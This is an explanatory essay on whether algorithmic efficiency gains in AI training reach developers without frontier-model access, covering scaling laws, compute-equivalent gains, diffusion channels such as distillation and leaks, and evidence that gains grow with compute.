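# Whether algorithmic efficiency gains reach developers without access to frontier AI models or their technical details

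## What efficiency gains are and how they pass between developers

Algorithmic efficiency gains are changes in method or data that let a developer train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to the same performance with less computation. They are one of the main reasons AI models improve, alongside better chips and larger budgets. The few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. They find many of the gains themselves and now publish little about how they build their leading models. Other developers, from university groups to rival companies, cannot see the labs' unpublished methods and code, and usually don't have the trained models either. How far the gains reach these developers affects competition between companies and how long governments have before many developers can produce an ability that only a few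 companies can produce today.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The definition of training compute in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes both stages of training, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model using examples of good answers, feedback, or trial and error on tasks.

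Performance rises predictably with compute, and researchers call the formulas that describe the rise scaling laws. For language models the usual measure of performance is the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A common form of the law is

L(C) = L₀ + a · C⁻ᵇ

where C is the training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of test runs. Returns diminish steeply. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by only about 11 percent.

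Training costs fall both because hardware gets cheaper and because algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly that period, the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy about every nine months. Over four years, those rates would cut the cost fourfold through hardware and fortyfold through algorithms, or 160-fold together, which is close to the actual fall in price. Only the fortyfold part is an algorithmic efficiency gain. Anyone can in principle buy the cheaper chips, but a developer has to learn the better algorithms from somewhere.

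### Measuring a gain

Because compute predicts performance so regularly, it can be used as a common unit for measuring very different kinds of improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model with training compute C, add the new technique, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. This allows the gain to vary with the size of the training run.

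Suppose a method has a gain of 4 at every scale. A result that took 10²⁴ FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10²³. A developer that still uses 10²⁴ FLOP gets the performance that once required 4 × 10²⁴. If both small and large developers know about the method, it reduces the compute a small developer needs to match existing results and raises the performance a large developer can reach.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute, since many techniques help only in one domain. Gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in small models, the total gain was 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. A developer that misses one technique out of ten may therefore lose less than that technique's published gain.

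### Kinds of gain

Some gains come from the architecture, the layout of the network. The best-known case is the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. The Transformer's advantage appears to grow with compute. A more recent change is the mixture of experts, in which only some sections of the network run for each token. Gundlach and colleagues put its efficiency gain at a factor of about 2, based on estimates in the literature.

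The optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Replacing an older optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, with one called Adam is a typical gain of this kind. In the same team's small-scale tests, the choice of optimizer changed efficiency by a factor of less than 2.

Data selection means filtering, removing duplicates and choosing better text. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to 3 for its compute-equivalent gain but judged them too uncertain to include in their totals. Much larger claims exist. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, through pruning, deduplication and curation alone. This comparison covers only some benchmarks, and it measures parameters rather than training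 compute, so it does not give a compute-equivalent gain.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found, with a model they named Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction improves compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 across much of the range of compute in current use. The gain is unusual because it can be stated in one sentence, so any developer that hears the ratio can apply it the same day. A carefully filtered collection of trillions of tokens takes much more work to rebuild, even for a developer that knows the principle.

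Post-training gains can be very large, but they vary widely between tasks. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI refined using examples of people following instructions and a learned model of human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tasks, with none on many others. The refinement used about 0.3 percent as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques in their survey had gains above 5. They derived these figures from other people's published results and express little confidence in any single one. Because such techniques can take so little compute, an outside developer who already has a capable model can try them without a frontier lab's budget.

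### Three degrees of exclusion

An outside developer may lack a model's unpublished technical details, its weights (the parameters learned in training), or any way to use the model.

Nearly everyone outside a lab lacks the technical details of its models, including people who have the weights. Academics who download an open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek can run it, study it and train it further, but they do not learn how the company chose its data or which experiments failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla cites for releasing a model's weights, data and training code together.

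Labs also withhold the weights of closed models. University groups and companies that release their own open models typically use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that takes queries and returns answers. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a version of the model, which stays under the lab's control. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted.

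Other developers cannot use the model at all, because they work in a country the lab does not serve or for a company it refuses as a customer. When a lab keeps a model unreleased, no outside developer can use it, apart from any partners the lab selects. Access differs by model, though, so a company that one lab turns away can still download open-weight models from another.

### How a gain travels

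A gain can pass from one developer to another in at least seven ways:

- Publication. Once DeepMind had published the Chinchilla result, any developer could change the ratio of text to parameters in its next training run.

- Released weights. The files reveal the architecture, and a developer can start from them and skip the cost of pre-training. They do not contain the training data or the code that produced them.

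- Researchers changing jobs. People bring along what they remember, including what did not work, which papers seldom record.

- Independent discovery. Two groups that start from the same earlier research often arrive at the same idea.

- The bare knowledge that something works. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed with GPT-3 that a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type went on improving and could learn a task from a few examples in its input. Competitors then knew that an expensive attempt of their own was likely to pay off. A result of this kind is useful even with no method attached.

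- Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 on a range of benchmarks when a small model learns from a larger model's detailed explanations, at about 2.5 percent of the small model's training compute. Some developers collect such outputs from commercial models on a large scale.

- Leaks and theft. In 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published an account of GPT-4's architecture, parameter count and training data, all of which OpenAI had withheld. Pilz and colleagues also point to industrial espionage, in which a competitor or a state steals the weights themselves.

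Which of these channels a developer can use depends on how much access it has to the model. Papers, hiring, independent discovery and the knowledge that something is possible require no access. Studying the architecture directly or building on the trained parameters requires the weights. Distillation requires only the model's outputs, so a paying customer can do it, but a developer that the lab refuses to serve has to get the outputs indirectly or distil a different model. A developer that can't use the model at all also loses its help with everyday research work, such as writing code.

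It is hard to establish which channel carries the most gains. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that gains from frontier labs were spreading only through leaks and parallel innovation, but added in a note that employees switching companies had become the main route. These are informed impressions, and they do not quite agree.

### What labs publish now

Frontier labs once described most of what they did. In 2019, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms. A year later, Brown and colleagues published a table giving the number of layers, batch size and learning rate of eight GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their appendices covered the filtering of web text, the training settings and the total compute. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so outsiders knew most of how the model was made but did not have the model itself. Users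 of many open-weight models today have the weights but not most of these details.

OpenAI began disclosing less with GPT-4 in March 2023. It omitted the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute and dataset construction from its report, citing competition and safety. For later models, the company has scattered information across system cards (documents mainly about a model's abilities and risks), launch posts and web pages, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series.

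Other companies have also become less open, although the size of the shift is easy to overstate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. But the team also made several indicators stricter that year, according to the project's public summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and it scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero in 2025 on basic information about the model, such as its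 size and architecture.

Developers have become less open with training code since 2020. Stanford HAI found that about as many notable models from that year had open-source training code as had unreleased code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for 4.

This secrecy also makes it harder to measure how far gains spread. In December 2026, Ritchie went through a timeline of the leading models and found none for which the company had reported its training compute (*AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, 2026). For nearly all of the models from the past year, outside researchers could not produce even a rough estimate. The estimates that exist for other models can be off by a factor of up to 30. When a closed model outperforms an open one, an outsider often cannot tell whether the lab had a better method or simply used more compute.

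## Three views on who gets the gains

Despite the labs' secrecy, open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months on average on its combined index of benchmarks. People interpret this short gap in three ways. Some think good ideas reach everyone before long, whatever the labs do. Others think frontier labs keep a growing share of their gains to themselves, so the gap will probably widen. A third group thinks outsiders keep up mainly by using the frontier labs' models and would fall further behind without them. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

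### The case that gains reach everyone

Many past improvements took little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/7,500 of GPT-3's training compute, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, although some take many chips to test. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that US limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress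 in rival countries.

The count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything the closed labs invented and kept secret. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, over three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Small developers can also use many of the published methods at once. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without several known techniques. The techniques they expected to help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. They conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot stop it. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach describes a related argument by the researcher Sara Hooker, who points to small newer models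 that beat much larger older ones. For example, Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion). But this comparison, like the OLMo one, is based on parameters rather than training compute.

People in this camp also doubt that the best methods stay secret. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences, which researchers carry in their heads from one employer to the next. Toner leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people in Silicon Valley discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends, while Chinese labs build openly on one another's work.

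Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that advances spread, writing in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that "nothing stays secret forever." Each time a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, they argue, rivals work out the key advances and copy them. They estimate that open models catch up in half the time in each new era. Their figures fit this only roughly, since catching up took 8.5 months for the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and between 4.8 and 6 months for the first reliable agents. They also still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily work to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored higher in their tests. And they count distillation among the ways rivals catch up, so their evidence doesn't show that rivals could have caught up by copying ideas alone.

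Lambert, who builds open models, makes a more modest claim. He had expected the leading American labs to pull away because they have far larger budgets for compute and data, but he finds that they lead by only "relatively fine margins". He suggests that the scaling laws may be the reason, since returns to compute diminish steeply. He still thinks open models will most likely stay six to nine months behind.

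### The case that frontier labs keep their gains

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the opposite case in *Situational Awareness*, his book-length manuscript of June 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of how soon AI would match human experts. His argument about algorithmic secrets, in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, is largely separate from that forecast.

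Aschenbrenner writes that until about 2022, researchers published nearly everything, including the Transformer, the Chinchilla ratio and the mixture of experts, so any company with enough money could build a fairly good model. Since then, he says, the leading labs have stopped publishing, and almost all progress at the frontier happens inside them. He puts algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. A lab that kept two years of this progress to itself would have an advantage equivalent to ten times the compute, and four years would give it a hundred times. He also expected developers to run short of training text. The labs were privately working on ways around that limit, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and a developer without those methods could not make up for them by buying more chips.

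All of this depended on the labs keeping their secrets, which Aschenbrenner thought they were doing very badly. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and employees talked about them at parties. But he considered the secrets "defensible", because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He compared the labs with quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge for years even though an employee could reveal the secrets behind it in an hour's conversation.

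He expected large gaps to appear within a couple of years, including between closed and open models. A four-month average lag in 2026 is shorter than he predicted for labs that kept their secrets. It could mean that the secrets were worth less than he thought or that they leaked, as he feared, but the lag alone isn't enough to tell which.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made part of the same case. In a March 2025 interview, published as CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He and Toner agree that the secrets can be very short. This makes them easy to leak, but it also gives labs good reason to guard them, because a lab can lose a great deal through one conversation.

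Secrecy may not be the labs' main advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs, so a developer with less compute can test fewer ideas. Pay also matters. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

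Some gains also appear only at scale. Sanderson's team puts the Transformer and the mixture of experts in this group. In the team's tests, such techniques made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that progress at small budgets has been far slower than researchers had assumed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of Sanderson's team argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

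A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* disagreed, arguing that an improvement doesn't have to work equally well on small models as long as small experiments can identify it. Researchers first found the Transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention (a way to save memory) in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some ten million times smaller than a current frontier run. The argument seems right about discovery, and Barnett's figures support it, but it leaves open how many promising ideas fail in larger tests and how much a developer has to spend to find out which ones fail.

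Frontier labs may also gain from using their own best models in research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged this effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. The effect could then widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### The case that outsiders depend on frontier models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", though many observers had taken their fast progress as proof that good engineering could overcome US chip limits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also concludes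 that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The practice goes well beyond these three companies. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese models' abilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States. The American contribution arrives through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and everyday help from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer consider what would happen if American labs slowed down. Chinese developers would soon catch up if their progress is mostly homegrown,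 but they would slow down too if it mostly comes from American models. If this division is right, the present gap is weak evidence of what outsiders could do alone.

In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic estimated that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of stopping distillation from that of stopping the evasion. The paper treats advanced chips as the critical bottleneck, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports.

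Anthropic is well placed to count suspicious accounts, but it cannot see how much those accounts improved its rivals' models. It also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its products. Toner accepts that Chinese companies distil American models and get some benefit, but thinks this is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they keep up. Distillation can replace or speed up some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but the developer still has to do the rest. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

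Lambert thinks constant distillation largely explains how open models keep up, which puts him partly in this camp. But he expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts rather than from another model's answers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

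### Epoch AI's test of asymmetry

*Keeping up with the GPTs* brings these arguments together by asking whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. A gap this large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A "compute-poor" developer can innovate faster than the leaders, replicate their innovations, or use their models to improve its own. Each of these approaches narrows the gap only if it helps the compute-poor developer more than it helps the leaders.

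The arithmetic is simple. Let C be a developer's compute and g the factor by which its efficiency improves. The gap in effective compute is then

gap = (C of the leader × g of the leader) / (C of the outsider × g of the outsider)

If the leader starts with ten times the compute and both become four times as efficient, the gap is 40 to 4, which is still tenfold. Other combinations give very different results:

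| Case | Leader's gain | Outsider's gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the whole gain | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Only the outsider gains | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| The outsider gets half the gain | 4 | 2 | 20 |

To draw level, the outsider's efficiency would have to improve ten times as much as the leader's.

Epoch AI doubts that innovation can help developers with less compute catch up with the leaders. Innovation may well favour the leaders, because they can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Still, a shortage of compute may push developers to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has found some notable ones.

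Outsiders do sometimes rebuild a breakthrough within months, as in the cases the essay gives. But leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their papers and weights, and people move in both directions between rich and poor labs. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the work of research.

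Using rivals' models comes closest to passing the test. Frontier labs distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the lab with the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. A threefold advantage, for example, would reduce the gap to about 3.3-fold. This guess is weak because it rests on a few comparisons, some measuring savings in training data and others savings in parameters.

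The essay concludes that compute-poor labs probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though one of its own examples suggests otherwise. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, and R1 came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks. The essay treats reasoning models as an exception because the method gave a much larger boost than most innovations do, but another breakthrough of that size could produce another exception.

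### Doing more and closing the gap

The test separates two questions that people often confuse. Absolute availability is whether an outsider can now train a better model than it could before, and relative availability is whether it has moved closer to the leader. If both gain fourfold, the outsider can do much more but is no closer to the leader. An outsider that gets only half the leader's gain can still do more than before, but it falls further behind.

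Amodei used the same distinction to explain why DeepSeek's success had not made export controls pointless. He told CFR that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, but that at any moment more chips still produce a better model. If the cost of a model falls from $1 billion to $10 million, a company with $1 billion can build a much better one. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in cost the access effect and the improvement at a fixed budget the performance effect.

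At the fourfold rate, efficiency grows about tenfold in 20 months (4^1.66 ≈ 10). An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would therefore take about 20 months to reach the leader's present level, even if it got every efficiency gain immediately. The observed lag averages four months. Growing budgets must explain part of the difference. Distillation, benchmarks that overstate open models' abilities, and a compute gap smaller than tenfold for the models in question may also contribute. The short lag therefore doesn't show by itself that ideas spread freely.

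Whether absolute or relative availability matters more depends on what one is worried about. A government that wants to know when many groups will be able to build a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks should ask about absolute availability. A company that competes with OpenAI for customers cares more about relative availability. Barnett worries that dangerous abilities may become cheap enough to escape control, while Aschenbrenner worries about which country leads. Both could be right, because efficiency gains can make older abilities widely available while the leader keeps or extends its advantage. But if outsiders depend heavily on frontier models, losing access would make them improve more slowly and fall further behind.

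### Where the views part on the facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that researchers can at least partly measure:

- How large the gains are on small budgets. If the biggest ones grow with compute, a small developer gets less than the published factor even when it knows the method perfectly.

- Whether cheap experiments can identify methods that work at large scale. Barnett's count suggests that they often can, while Sanderson's team stresses the compute needed to confirm the most important ones.

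- How long it takes to rebuild a hidden method. Cloutier and colleagues see catch-up times of months and falling. Aschenbrenner thought that well-kept secrets could put a lab years ahead.

- How much of a lab's advantage fits into a few sentences. A departing employee can pass on a short idea, but not necessarily a large dataset, a body of code or a team's experience of what fails.

- How much outsiders gain from frontier models. Anthropic says a significant part of its rivals' advances, Epoch AI guesses at a several-fold saving in compute, and Toner says that public information does not make the contribution clear.

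- How much gets out through leaks and theft. If these account for much of the present closeness, better security at the labs could widen the gap even though the open literature stayed just as large.

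## Whether the gains are as large for small training budgets

Recent experiments suggest that better training methods have helped developers with small budgets, such as a university group with a few chips, far less than they have helped OpenAI or Google. According to the most widely cited figure, methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade, but that factor probably doesn't apply at every scale. Nobody has tested this directly at the scale of a frontier model.

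### Where the 22,000-fold figure comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models on three standard collections of text. For each model they had the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss. They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

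L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants. The team then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2020 model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

In the team's preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is nearly threefold a year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, a rate of about this size multiplies up to 22,000. (Later papers usually date the figure from 2012.)

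Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They warned that recent innovations might do little or nothing for much smaller models, and said they had no compelling evidence that applying every modern method could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

Their equation multiplies every model's effective size by the same factor in a given year, so it can't show whether small models gained less. The team also tried versions whose exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well, so the question remains open.

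Anson Ho, the first author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the team also made a "clearly false" assumption that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### How a gain can grow with compute

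Let C again be the old method's compute and C/f(C) what the new method needs to match it. Suppose that

f(C) = 10 · (C / 10¹⁸)^0.25

At a training budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the bracketed term equals 1 and the gain is 10. At 10²² FLOP, the term equals 10,000, its fourth root is 10, and the gain is 100. If the gain did not depend on the training budget, it would be 10 in both cases.

| Compute with the old method | Compute with a constant gain of 10 | Compute with the growing gain |
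|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| 10²² | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ |

If a developer with a training budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP and another with 10²⁰ FLOP both adopt the method with the growing gain, the smaller one gets a result that used to take 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the larger one gets a result that used to take 10²² FLOP. Both are better off, but the gap between them, measured in the old method's compute, grows from 1,000 times to 10,000 times, even though nobody kept anything secret.

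Gains of this shape arise when two methods have scaling laws with different exponents. Let the removable part of the loss be a₁ · C^(−b₁) for the old method and a₂ · C^(−b₂) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) = (a₁ / a₂)^(1/b₂) · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the two scaling laws have equal exponents, the gain is the same at any training compute C. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with C for as long as both laws hold.

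### Experiments on small Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations account for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older version, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from applying normalization before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking word order, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, by 1.17.

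The combined gain of 7.9 mentioned earlier includes the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. The gains from the four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 overlap about as strongly. Multiplying their separate gains gives 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. The team compares measuring each change separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than in its original car, so the swap would exaggerate the engine's share of the car's progress. The 1.33 comes from fitted curves. Individual training runs give a combined gain of 2.7, which is still below 3.55.

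The team then used estimates from other papers to account for the mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens). The gains at this scale still multiplied to only 75.8, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The removable loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With these values, the formula above gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, which almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At a removable loss of 3.4, the threshold used in the component tests, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a stricter threshold of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. An early-style Transformer without the later improvements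 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every scale.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the team uses for 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
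| Total | about 3,360 |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together give a 1,309-fold gain. Because gains multiply, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88). At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, all the decade's progress might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give over ten years.

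The gain from the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale, but for a different reason. OpenAI's earlier recommendation was close to right for models of the size its researchers had tested, but became worse as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula by which the correction improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³, so a developer training at the lower level loses little by not knowing about it.

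### Extrapolating from tiny models

The largest gain in these experiments was a factor of 29, so the factor of 352 and the total of 3,360 are extrapolations. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the paper used training runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP. How gains depend on scale might change over such a wide range. The current version's 2023 figure is still for training compute about four orders of magnitude above 10¹⁸ FLOP.

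Small errors in the exponents grow very large over that range. When the team raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the progress in every variant, so their dominance is more believable than any particular total.

The experiments could overstate or understate the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the models in the experiments processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage over older designs on passages of more than 1,000 tokens.

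The gain from mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues set at a constant factor of 2, may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

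### Public methods with unequal benefits

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large training budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. This is little evidence about the effects of secrecy, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla result were both public, and small developers gained less from them only because they had less compute. Frontier labs may now have unpublished methods whose gains also grow with scale, but a study of public innovations up to 2023 can't detect them.

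The outsider's size also matters. A single modern AI chip can carry out 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 400 million times as much. For a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, scale-dependence makes only a modest difference. With the exponents above, ten times the compute lowers the removable loss by 14 percent for LSTMs and 19 percent for Transformers. A thousand times the compute lowers it by 37 and 47 percent, respectively. The argument therefore applies much more to students and small research groups than to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

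An old scale-dependent gain also doesn't keep widening the gap by itself. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained on growing budgets. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. The advantage over LSTMs grows because the budgets grow, and it needs no new algorithms to do so. Two developers who both use Transformers move further apart only if their budgets do, or if one of them finds something new.

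This may encourage governments that want to limit dangerous AI. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, but Forethought argues that a cap would work better than that assumption implies. Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, it compares two efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025: 21,400-fold if training budgets grew as they did historically, and 155-fold if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months at the fixed budget, compared with every 7 months at the growing one. But most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, and a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow developers a million times more compute than the fixed budget in this comparison.

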